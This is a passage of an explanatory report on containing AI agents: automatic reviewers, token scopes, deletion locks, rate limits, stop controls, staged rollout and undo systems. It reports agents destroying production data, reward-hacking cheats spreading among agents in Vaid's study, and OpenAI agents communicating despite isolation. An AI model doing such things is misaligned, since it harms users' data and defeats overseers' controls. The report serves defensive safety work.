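| Paid testers reading prompts | Clearly dangerous commands | 86.4% | 864 |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11.0% | 110 |
| Auto mode, earlier test | 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | 170 |
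| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% | 97 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. The tired testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both checks would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

As with flagged accounts, the share of blocks that are mistakes depends on how rare risky actions are. If one action in 1,000 is risky, a million actions include 1,000 risky ones and 999,000 ordinary ones. Wrongly blocking 0.4% of the ordinary actions would stop about 4,000 of them, and roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. That is tolerable if the agent only has to try again after each mistaken block, but it would be much worse if each one ended the session or interrupted a person.

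The 170 misses are also unlikely to be independent. A reviewer that mistakes one vague request for permission will probably do so again with similar requests, so an agent could get the same kind of deletion past it repeatedly.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The lower rate with auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

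### When the command looks harmless

The dangerous commands in the tester experiment were recognizable from their text. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode, with a substitute reviewer model, on their 102 tasks with hidden effects, and 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The substitute may perform worse than Anthropic's own reviewer, but no model can reliably judge what a script does from a command that contains only the script's name.

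Their alternative, called Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. In one task, a user asked for a routine database update, but the command also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update it needed. Replacing auto mode's check with Caper, while keeping the same agent and reviewer model, reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. In a separate harness, Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, compared with 61.8% for the same reviewer without a report.

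Caper can undo only what happens inside the copy. It cannot recall an email or restore a volume on another company's servers, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. The reviewer learns that the command tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done. Caper therefore helps far more with local files than with mass emails or a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

### How often should a person confirm?

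Some engineers want a person to confirm every destructive step. Amazon's peer review for production access, introduced after the Kiro event, follows this principle, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The best argument for this is that a person may know something that isn't in the session, such as which of two similarly named databases customers are using. Willison objects to AI-based protections against planted instructions because they can give different answers to the same input, and he wants a robust sandbox by default. His objection also applies to AI-based protections against accidents, though people are inconsistent too.

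The opposing view is that frequent prompts make confirmation meaningless. Zhong and colleagues would save the user's attention for sensitive access and a final review of the changes. OpenAI likewise wants low-risk actions to run without interruption and higher-risk ones to stop for review. The two views are closer than they sound, because much depends on which actions count as destructive. A build that replaces temporary files technically destroys files hundreds of times a day, and nobody benefits from confirming each replacement.

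The evidence favours fewer prompts, but that alone would not be enough, since even the fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Prompts also need to explain what the command would do. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may engage more with a plan because it describes the work as a whole and appears less often, although they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A direct test would ask people to confirm only irreversible actions, state the effect of each in plain words, and count how many dangerous ones they refuse.

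Asking a person to approve risky actions can make things worse if it replaces blocking them. Suppose the automatic reviewer flags 830 of 1,000 risky actions and passes them to a user, who refuses 17% of them. About 689 of the flagged actions go ahead, along with the 170 that the reviewer missed, for a total of 859. If the reviewer had blocked all 830, only the 170 would have gone ahead. Blocking by default and letting a person make exceptions is therefore safer than asking by default, but it creates more work for users whose legitimate actions the reviewer blocks.

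When an automatic reviewer chooses which actions need a person's confirmation, the person isn't asked about the harmful actions it misses. A fixed rule avoids this, for example by requiring confirmation for every database deletion and every email to more than 100 people. The harness can easily apply such a rule when the agent uses a dedicated tool, because the request names the database or lists the recipients. Applying the rule to a shell command is much harder, because the command may only name a script that contains the deletion.

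## How can an agent's reach be limited in advance?

A limit is most dependable when the system that receives the agent's requests enforces it. A deletion hidden inside a script can get past a filter that checks only the command, but the request still has to reach the server that holds the data, which can refuse it whatever the agent intended. Most of the controls below can be enforced this way, though each has a gap.

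| Control | What enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived token | The service that accepts the token | Mistakes within the token's scope |
| Separate production credentials | The service, if the agent holds only the staging set | Production credentials left where the agent can read them |
| Deletion lock | The cloud provider | The data inside the locked resource |
| Cap on objects per action | The service that carries out the action | The same action repeated |
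| Rate limit | The service that carries out the action | One bulk action, or a slow error that nobody notices |
| Circuit breaker | The harness or a separate monitor | Harm that does not show in the measured signal |
| Stop control | The harness, or the service that cancels the token | Everything the agent has already done |

### Tokens and production credentials

Suppose a company has three Railway workspaces, each with four projects, and each project has a production and a staging environment, making 24 environments in total. Railway offers four levels of access, and the level an agent is given determines how many of the 24 it can damage.

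| Level | What it reaches | Environments exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access | 24 |
| Workspace token | One workspace | 8 |
| Project token | One environment in one project | 1 |
| OAuth, for outside applications | The workspaces or projects that the user picks | 2 to 24 |

The token at PocketOS was an account token and, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, long-lived. OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, so one left in a file soon becomes useless. But expiry doesn't prevent a nine-second deletion with a fresh token, and an application can also request a second token that renews the first.

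Railway describes its three kinds of API token as differing in where they work, not in which actions they permit, so a project token for a production environment can presumably still delete that environment's database. Only OAuth adds levels of access, from viewer to admin. Crane was wrong that every Railway token reaches everything, but his criticism of how much a token can do where it works was reasonable.

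Limiting the kinds of action an agent can take is harder on the agent's side. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that one command-line program often handles both harmless reads and destructive requests. Blocking the program also stops the reads, but if the agent can run it and is only told to avoid one option, it can still make the destructive request. A token that permits reading but not deletion lets the agent use the program for reads and prevents it from deleting anything.

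A token can also limit how many times an agent calls a tool. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a harness that issues a separate token for each tool, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. An agent that needs to remove three temporary files could receive a token for three calls to the delete tool. However, the harness counts calls, not the objects they affect, so a call that deletes 10,000 files still counts as one call.

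Keeping separate credentials for production limits an agent only if it cannot obtain the production set. Abdelwahab explains that on Railway, an administrator can mark an environment as restricted. Other members then cannot see its settings or logs, but they can still deploy new code to it. An agent with such a member's access would not find production passwords there, but it could deploy code that damages production data.

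### Deletion locks

A deletion lock blocks deletion even by people and programs that otherwise have permission. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, an administrator can lock one resource or a whole group, and anything added to the group later inherits the lock. If one resource in a group is locked, Azure blocks deletion of the whole group, according to Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure*. A similar lock would probably have stopped the destroy command at DataTalks.Club, because that command removed the database itself.

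The lock protects a resource but not the data in it. An agent cannot delete a locked database server, but it can delete every row in the server's databases. It can also delete the files in a locked storage account. Account owners can remove locks, so a lock may only add one step for an agent that runs with an owner's credentials.

### Caps and rate limits

Microsoft Entra Connect, which copies changes from a company's own staff directory to its cloud directory, by default blocks any batch of more than 500 deletions. In one ordinary case Microsoft describes, someone renames a unit in the company's directory, the unit is no longer among those the software copies, and every account in it becomes due for deletion. Because the software compiles the full list of deletions first, it can stop before deleting any accounts and email an administrator.

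The cap applies to each cycle, and Microsoft notes that cycles run every 30 minutes, so a fault that deleted 500 accounts per cycle would remove 24,000 in a day without exceeding the cap. A company with 300 accounts could lose all of them at once without reaching it. Microsoft tells customers to set a number that fits their size. Administrators can also switch the cap off to allow a large deletion, and may forget to switch it back on.

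An agent that deletes accounts one at a time never presents a full list, so the service has to count deletions over a period and limit them. The right limit depends on how quickly somebody would notice a problem and how many wrongful deletions the company could tolerate. If noticing takes two hours and the company could tolerate 100, the limit should be 50 an hour. At that rate, deleting 40,000 accounts would take 800 hours, or more than a month, so a fixed rate limit is a poor fit for large jobs that are mostly correct.

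### Circuit breakers and stop controls

A circuit breaker can restrict an agent without halting it completely. *SafeHarness* sorts tools into five levels of risk, from read-only to destructive. When it detects trouble, it first switches off the destructive tools and then, if necessary, those that use the network. The agent can still read files and explain what it was doing.

Choosing the signal is the hard part. *SafeHarness* reacts to signs of an attack, but an agent that closes the wrong accounts may look just like one that closes the right ones. For accidents, a better signal might be the share of closures that staff reverse, or a daily number of deletions far above normal. The deletion signal would also trip during a legitimate annual clean-up, and people who see many false alarms tend to raise the threshold.

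If no breaker trips, a person needs a way to stop the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a pause or stop function for 20. Four others ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company that has to halt 50 agents to stop one may well hesitate. The researchers did not test the controls, so even the documented ones may not work well in an emergency.

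*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined how often anyone stopped an AI system that was causing harm. Two language models coded about 1,400 incidents, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. That figure covers every kind of AI harm and includes some cases where a stop was not possible, so it does not measure how often stop buttons fail. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the obstacle was mostly technical for agents and mostly a lack of legal authority for economic and informational harms.

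Once an agent's token is cancelled, the server refuses its requests, though the agent may keep trying. This works without the agent's cooperation, unlike the orders Summer Yue typed to her email agent. On Railway, deleting an API token takes effect immediately. If a user withdraws an application's OAuth access, tokens it already holds can keep working for up to an hour. An agent closing one account a second could close another 3,600 in that time, so the operator needs to know in advance which kind of token each agent has.

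Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If an agent is moving customer records and deletes each old copy before it writes the new one, a stop between the two steps loses a record. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". Perez objects that such rules seldom specify what a safe state is or who may press the button.

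### Staged rollout

A staged rollout applies a change to a small group first and continues only after somebody has checked the result. Suppose a company asks an agent to close 40,000 inactive accounts, and the agent has chosen 1% of them wrongly. A single run would wrongly close 400. If the agent instead closes a random 300 and waits while staff check every one, the chance that this first wave contains at least one error is:

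1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

On average, the wave wrongly closes about three accounts. Staff can reopen them, find out why the agent chose them and correct the selection before the agent continues.

Rarer errors take a larger first wave to detect. If only 0.1% of the accounts are wrong, a wave of 300 has about a 26% chance of containing one, and the company needs about 3,000 accounts to reach 95%. That wave also wrongly closes about three accounts, compared with 40 in a single run. For an error rate p, a 95% chance of detection requires a first wave of about 3/p accounts, so the wave wrongly closes about three accounts however rare the error is.

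The waves can grow as confidence does, for example from 300 closures to 3,000 and then to the remaining 36,700. If no wrongful closures are found in the first two waves, the error rate is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean up to about 37 wrongful closures in the last wave.

The calculation assumes that the accounts in each wave are chosen at random. If the agent instead works from the oldest account to the newest, the first 300 may all date from 2009, while the errors may all be in accounts that came from a company acquired in 2020. The errors would then appear only in later waves.

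It also assumes that errors show up quickly, which is doubtful for inactive accounts because their owners rarely log in. Someone who uses a tax service once a year might not notice a mistaken closure for 11 months. The company therefore can't rely on complaints and has to check each closure against other evidence, such as recent payments. At three minutes per account, that takes 15 hours for 300 accounts and 150 hours for 3,000.

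Those checks have to be accurate, because if staff recognize only half of the wrongful closures, the chance of finding at least one among the 300 falls from 95% to 78%.

### The Google Cloud outage

On 12 June 2025 a software fault disrupted more than 70 Google Cloud products around the world, along with Gmail and nine other Workspace products. The outage lasted three hours, according to Google (2025). No AI agent was involved, but the outage shows what happens when a faulty change reaches everyone at once.

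*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google customer Ventrata, reprints Google's full incident report. Two weeks before the incident, Google engineers added a feature to the program that checks whether each request is authorized and within its quota. They released the code region by region, as good practice requires, and nothing failed because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, which nobody made during the rollout.

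That change came on 12 June and contained blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. The program could not handle the blanks, so it crashed everywhere and kept crashing each time it restarted.

The fault spread in seconds, much faster than Google's engineers could stop it. They were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten, but the off switch they had built in advance for the new feature took about 40 minutes to put into effect everywhere. In one large region, all the copies of the program restarted at once and overloaded the database they depended on, so recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

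Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that triggered the fault. An agent's staged rollout can fail in the same way. If none of the first 300 accounts has an unpaid refund, the first wave does not test what happens when the agent closes an account that has one. A cap on the number of changes would not have helped Google either, because somebody made only one change. An agent can likewise affect every customer by editing one shared setting.

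The outage also disabled part of the warning system. Google's first public report came about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page depended on the systems that had failed. Some customers' monitoring also ran on Google Cloud and failed too. An agent's monitor and stop control should therefore not run on a server that the agent can delete.

Google promised to spread such data gradually in future, even where it needs to be consistent worldwide almost immediately. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, had two outages in late 2025 in which a faulty change reached its entire network in seconds. It concluded that changes rarely need to spread that fast.

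Cloudflare now releases most of its configuration changes in waves and reverses them automatically if measurements of the network's health get worse. For the service that runs customers' programs, the first wave goes to customers who do not pay. This limits the damage from a failure, but the first wave could miss a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

### Why limits per agent fail for teams

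Suppose a company runs 200 agents and lets each delete up to 50 records a day. That limit is low for one agent, but together they can delete 10,000 records a day. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. Perez cites a report that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. That is about 58 each, which a per-agent limit might easily have allowed.

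Large numbers of agents would rarely fail at once if they made mistakes independently. If each of 200 agents had a separate 1% chance of going wrong on a given day, an average of two would go wrong per day, and ten or more would do so on fewer than one day in 10,000. If they all shared one fault that appeared on 1% of days, the average would still be two, but all 200 would go wrong together on three or four days a year.

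Real teams probably fall between these extremes. Agents often run the same model with the same instructions, and buying them from several companies may not help much. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem.

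Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against other agents copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record cheated too. When the record instead showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

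Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share three rounds later was 12% instead of 30%. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

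In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated when the warning came before the record had labelled the cheat, but 82% did when it came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

The effect appeared in all five OpenAI models and two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the result may depend on the setting as well as the company that made the model.

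The study measured cheating on programming tests, so it does not show that an agent would delete a database because a teammate had. Still, an agent might read in a shared log that a colleague had cleared an error by deleting a storage volume and that the system had accepted the repair. Nobody has established how often other agents would copy that. Vaid's results are a good reason to test agents in teams as well as alone, because the 7% cheating rate for single agents did not predict the 94% rate in teams.

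An honest mistake can also spread. *Airlock* (2026) describes how other agents can act on one agent's faulty output without exceeding their own permissions. If one agent wrongly lists 400 customers as inactive, a second may close their accounts and a third may email them about it. Stopping the first agent does not stop the other two once they have read the list. *Airlock* therefore proposes holding the outside actions of every agent the fault has reached while unaffected agents continue to work.

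### Limits per organization and per target

A company can keep many small allowances from adding up by giving all its agents one shared limit. With a total of 500 deletions a day, the 200 agents in the earlier example could delete at most 500 records between them instead of 10,000. Every request has to pass through one counter, which must update before each action. Otherwise, two agents could both use the last deletion.

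The running total in *Bounded Agents* is of this kind, but the paper's proof covers each chain of delegation separately. If one agent starts ten others in parallel, each with a remaining budget of 0.2, their combined budget is 2.0 unless all ten draw on the same total.

A limit can also be set on the target, meaning the database, website or person that the agent acts on. The cap in Entra Connect works roughly this way, since it counts deletions passed on to a directory regardless of who or what caused them. Only a limit on the target covers agents from several companies, because no operator can count what the others send.

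DSEwiki, the German wiki that OpenAI's agents flooded with posts, could have limited edits to 20 a day for the whole site. That would have been generous for its few human editors, but it would have held the agents to 600 posts in 30 days instead of about 17,000.

Companies need both a shared limit and a limit on each customer's database. Under a shared limit of 500 deletions, all 500 could hit one customer, while a limit on each database would still allow one deletion in each of 10,000 databases. Under either limit, a faulty agent can also use up the allowance and leave nothing for anyone else. Once the agents had used up DSEwiki's 20 edits, a person who wanted to correct a page would have had to wait until the next day. A company can reduce this problem by reserving part of the total for people, or by setting a smaller limit for each agent within the shared one.

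### What the limits cost

Limits also slow down work that would have gone well without them. A company that allows a day to check each of three waves needs three days for a job that an agent could finish in minutes. That delay hardly matters for inactive accounts, but it would be harmful if the accounts belonged to scammers. The delay can be short where software does the checking. Cloudflare, for example, started more than 50 gradual releases of one service in a single week.

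Some limits save time by making approval prompts unnecessary. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes that OpenAI's Codex can run without them because its sandbox limits the damage the agent can do.

Limits also block legitimate tasks, sometimes unexpectedly. In Azure, a deletion lock in the wrong place makes backups fail because the backup service can no longer remove its old copies. It can also prevent a group of machines from shrinking when demand falls, so the customer keeps paying for machines it doesn't need. A stricter, read-only lock prevents anyone from restarting a virtual machine. An administrator who discovers this during an outage will probably remove the lock.

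Permissions also need maintenance. If a company has 20 agents that each use 15 systems, it has 300 sets of permissions. Reviewing each one every three months, at five minutes a time, takes 100 hours a year, and the agents' tasks may change between reviews. Giving an agent broad access instead takes a few minutes once and avoids errors caused by missing permissions.

A support thread on Railway's site shows how users can end up creating tokens with more access than they need. In *API token doesn't work*, the user keril reported that a new token failed on every attempt with the message "Not Authorized". Another user asked whether the token was limited or account-wide, and the accepted solution relied on an account-wide token. The failed request was for the user's own name and email address, which Railway provides only to account-wide tokens. Railway's guide for agents recommends the narrowest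 token that will do the job, but it uses that same request as its example. Someone who follows the advice and then tries the example will get an error, and the quickest way to fix it is to create an account-wide token.

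## Which actions can be undone, and how?

An agent can make mistakes while staying within its limits, and the damage depends on what people can reverse. Actions fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What someone can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reversible | Editing a private file that has a version history | Restore the earlier version |
| Reversible for a limited time | Deleting a storage volume that the host keeps for two days | Cancel the deletion before the time runs out |
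| Open only to compensation | Charging a customer twice, or telling staff the wrong date | Refund the money or send a correction |
| Irreversible | Publishing a medical record, or deleting the only copy of a file | Limit further harm |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact undo. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must already have permission to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A leaked password fails the last condition. The owner can cancel the password to protect the account from then on, but cannot take back anything a stranger has already copied.

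You often can't tell from a tool's name whether its action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsent text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did so only if the page had saved it. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

Two researchers labelled 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. The labels are still drafts. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with suggestions from an AI model. He agreed with 75 of the labels and rated another 67 as harder to undo than first labelled.

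Requiring a person to confirm only actions that are hard to reverse did not reduce approval prompts when Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule of asking before every change. Prompts will probably fall only if more actions become reversible.

### Soft delete at Railway

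Railway moved one common action from the irreversible group to the time-limited one. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the company's dashboard handles the deletion of a volume:

1. The server checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second login step if the user has set one up.
2. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
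3. A background process waits. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
4. If nobody cancels, the process detaches the volume from the services that use it, destroys the data on the disk and tidies up the records.

If something goes wrong during this process, it removes the deletion time and reports the failure, so an error leaves the data in place.

The programming interface (API), which scripts and agents use, had no such delay until late April 2026. Abdelwahab explains that scripts for testing and releasing software relied on authorized requests running at once. But most scripts probably need a volume to stop being used, and few need its data erased immediately. A soft delete can take the volume out of use while keeping the data for a time.

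On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer's volume was deleted through the API. The customer asked for help in *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard. The API's documentation did warn that the deletion was permanent, but a user who had read only about the recovery window could easily have assumed that it covered API deletions too.

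A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced that volumes deleted through the API would also stay recoverable for 48 hours. It now delays the deletion of their backups too. Jer Crane noticed the loss of his database within minutes, so this window would have given him enough time to recover it.

The change has caused some confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user describes deleting a volume, seeing a success message, and then finding the volume still in the list. The user repeated the command several times before learning that Railway had queued the deletion. An agent could misread the same message and look for another way to delete the volume. The user also pointed out that a volume with no service attached does not appear in the dashboard, so nobody can see or cancel its deletion there. A message such as "queued, recoverable for 48 hours" would help both people and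 agents.

Other hosts keep deleted data for different periods. NetApp keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default. On Amazon's cloud, customers write their own retention rules. These also cover deletions by other AWS services, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*. Customers can exempt resources by tagging them, so an agent's token should not permit changes to those tags.

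If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 12-hour recovery window closes on Saturday morning and a 48-hour window on Sunday evening. A company whose staff return on Monday would miss both, unless somebody reads the warning email at home. A 30-day window would solve this, but the host would have to store 15 times as much deleted data as with a two-day window.

### Holding changes back with YoloFS

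A soft delete protects only one kind of object. After studying 290 reports of file damage, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that covers every change an agent makes to files on a Linux computer.

YoloFS stages an agent's file changes so that the user can discard them. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but keeps it on the disk. The agent therefore works as if its changes had taken effect, but it cannot commit them to the real files. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of added, changed, deleted and renamed files and either commits the changes or discards them.

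YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command changed. If the agent finds an unexpected change, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. The abandoned changes stay in the record, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what happened.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so if a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, such as a private login key, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user.

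The researchers tested self-correction on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program for tidying code also deleted the documentation. They used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and did not tell it to look for damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the 11 tasks, and in the other it detected something suspicious and asked the user first. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight of the 11.

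In the remaining three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.
- An installation script replaced the project's settings with defaults for a production system. The agent judged them safe.
- A tool for repairing settings reset two files, which the agent took for the expected repairs.

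All three changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But the test involved no people, so it is unclear how many users would have done so. Replacing the settings looks like something an installer might well do, but a test program with production settings could connect to the live system. Showing an agent the effects of a command works well when the effects are plainly odd, but much less well when they look like part of the task.

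A second test measured how often the tools interrupted the user, with 112 routine tasks such as copying a file or searching a folder.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Average interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Across all 112 tasks, YoloFS cut Claude Code's approval prompts from about 100 to about 45. It needed none inside the project folder, because the user could still reverse any change there. Codex did equally well on this measure by running commands in a sandbox, but it cannot restore what the agent deletes there. The count excludes the final review of the changes, which may be quick after a short task. After a long session, the review could list hundreds of files, and people may approve them as carelessly as they approve prompts.

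YoloFS controls files on one computer. If a staged script also sends a request to a server, the server acts on it at once, and discarding the file changes later does not undo that action.

### Undo buttons that restore only a part

Several products already have an undo feature, but it usually reverses less than its name suggests. Anthropic's Claude Code has a rewind command that returns the code to its state before an earlier request. It restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files that a shell command changed or deleted. Many of the worst deletions have come from shell commands, so rewinding would not have reversed them. The command also usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task.

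Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a feature for undoing steps in a kit for building agents. The feature restores the session's own data but leaves the developer to handle outside systems. After a rewind, the model no longer receives the undone steps, so an agent that had already sent an email might send it again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists such duplicates as a known hazard of restarting agents. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

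A complete restore can also do harm if someone else has changed the same data in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a person change another paragraph, and then restored the copy the agent had started from. This erased both edits. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the person had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

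In one database case, an agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo command dropped the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that only compared the two states would have reported success. An undo therefore also needs a check for changes other people have made since the agent acted.

### What makes a backup useful

A backup can reverse a deletion long after a holding period has ended, but only if the backup wasn't deleted too. Because wiping a volume also wipes its backups, Railway recommends exporting databases separately. A backup must therefore first be stored in a different location from the original data, preferably with another provider. A live mirror of the database can't replace a backup, because it copies a mistaken deletion within seconds.

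Keeping backups under separate credentials matters as much as keeping them far away. If an agent can find one token that reaches both the database and a distant backup, the distance gives no protection. It is safer to let the backup program add copies but not delete any, and to have expired copies deleted from an account that no agent can use.

The backup schedule determines how much data a restore can recover. Railway's *Backups* lists three schedules that a customer can turn on. If an agent damages records without anyone noticing, the last clean copy is at most one interval old at the time of the damage, and it remains available until its retention period ends.

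| Schedule | Kept for | Most recent work lost | Last clean copy expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | Up to 1 day | 5 to 6 days after the mistake |
| Weekly | 27 days | Up to 7 days | 20 to 27 days after |
| Monthly | 89 days | Up to 30 days | 59 to 89 days after |

A company that keeps only daily copies has less than a week to discover the damage. One that keeps daily, weekly and monthly copies has about two months, but it can lose up to a month of work if it discovers the damage late.

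Restoring a backup on Railway also carries a risk, because it removes all newer backups. Someone who doesn't know when the damage began should therefore start with the newest backup and work backwards. Railway does keep the current volume, and mounts the restored one only after the user reviews the change.

Finally, somebody has to test restoring from a backup before it is needed. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 blamed the loss of a whole season's edit partly on a failed backup, and a backup can fail without anyone noticing until they try to use it. It may omit a table, or need a decryption key that was stored only on the lost server. A useful test restores last night's copy to an empty machine, compares the number of records with the live system and times the process. The time matters because a business such as PocketOS loses more of its customers' trust with each hour that its records are missing,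 even if it eventually recovers them all.

### Compensating actions

Many actions cannot be undone by restoring an earlier version, so the best available remedy is another action that offsets the first. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this idea to the saga pattern, which database researchers described in 1987. In a saga, a long job is divided into steps that each have a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

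*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at the University of California, Berkeley, to make agents' actions reversible. It argues that people can judge the result of an action more easily than they can judge the code beforehand, so an agent should act first and let the person reverse what they dislike. The system pairs each action with an undo action written by a developer or a language model. For files and databases, it can test model-written pairs in an isolated container. Where no undo exists, as with email, it limits what the agent can access. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements.

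GoEX's weak point was its reliance on a model to write the undo actions, since a model that misjudges an action may misjudge its reversal too. For example, the command it writes to undo sending one Slack message might delete several. Patil and colleagues accepted that the model could be wrong once about each new kind of action, which is tolerable for a chat message but much less so for a payroll. After that first attempt, GoEX would record whether the reversal had worked.

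Most later systems plan the recovery before the agent acts or hold back actions they cannot reverse. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM works out the compensating steps when it plans the job. STRATUS, which repairs cloud systems, has a separate undo agent that records executed actions and reverses them if the repair makes things worse.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts each action by whether it can be reversed. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The bookings go ahead immediately because the agent can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee. Atomix holds the email until everything else has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email, so the customer doesn't receive a false confirmation.

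Atomix finished 17 of 30 customer-service tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or half-completed changes in a test where 30% of tool calls went wrong. Restarting from a saved checkpoint did about as well, with 16 (53%), while the other methods managed at most 7%. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. Those results depend on correct labels, because if a developer marks email as reversible, it goes out at once. Atomix also does not check what an email says, so a false message goes out as soon as the other steps have succeeded, unless the developer adds such a check.

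*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check for the task as a whole. The system keeps file changes in a shadow copy and outgoing messages in a queue, then examines them together before it releases anything. For example, an agent might read logs that contain a secret key, summarize them and post the summary to colleagues, which could leak the key even though each step looks reasonable alone. In 45 risky test workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Once a message has left the queue, Cordon too can only record it and help to compensate for it.

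*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can also fail. A hotel may refuse a late cancellation, or a refund may go to a closed account. If each of ten compensating steps works 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, all ten work only about 60% of the time. Repeating a step that seems to have failed is risky because the first attempt may have gone through without a reply. A customer could get two refunds, for example. It is safer to check the other company's records first.

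Correcting a bulk mistake usually takes another bulk action. If an agent sends a wrong message to 12,000 people and each spends one minute reading the correction, the correction takes up another 200 hours of their time. The correction can also contain a mistake, so it needs a staged rollout too.

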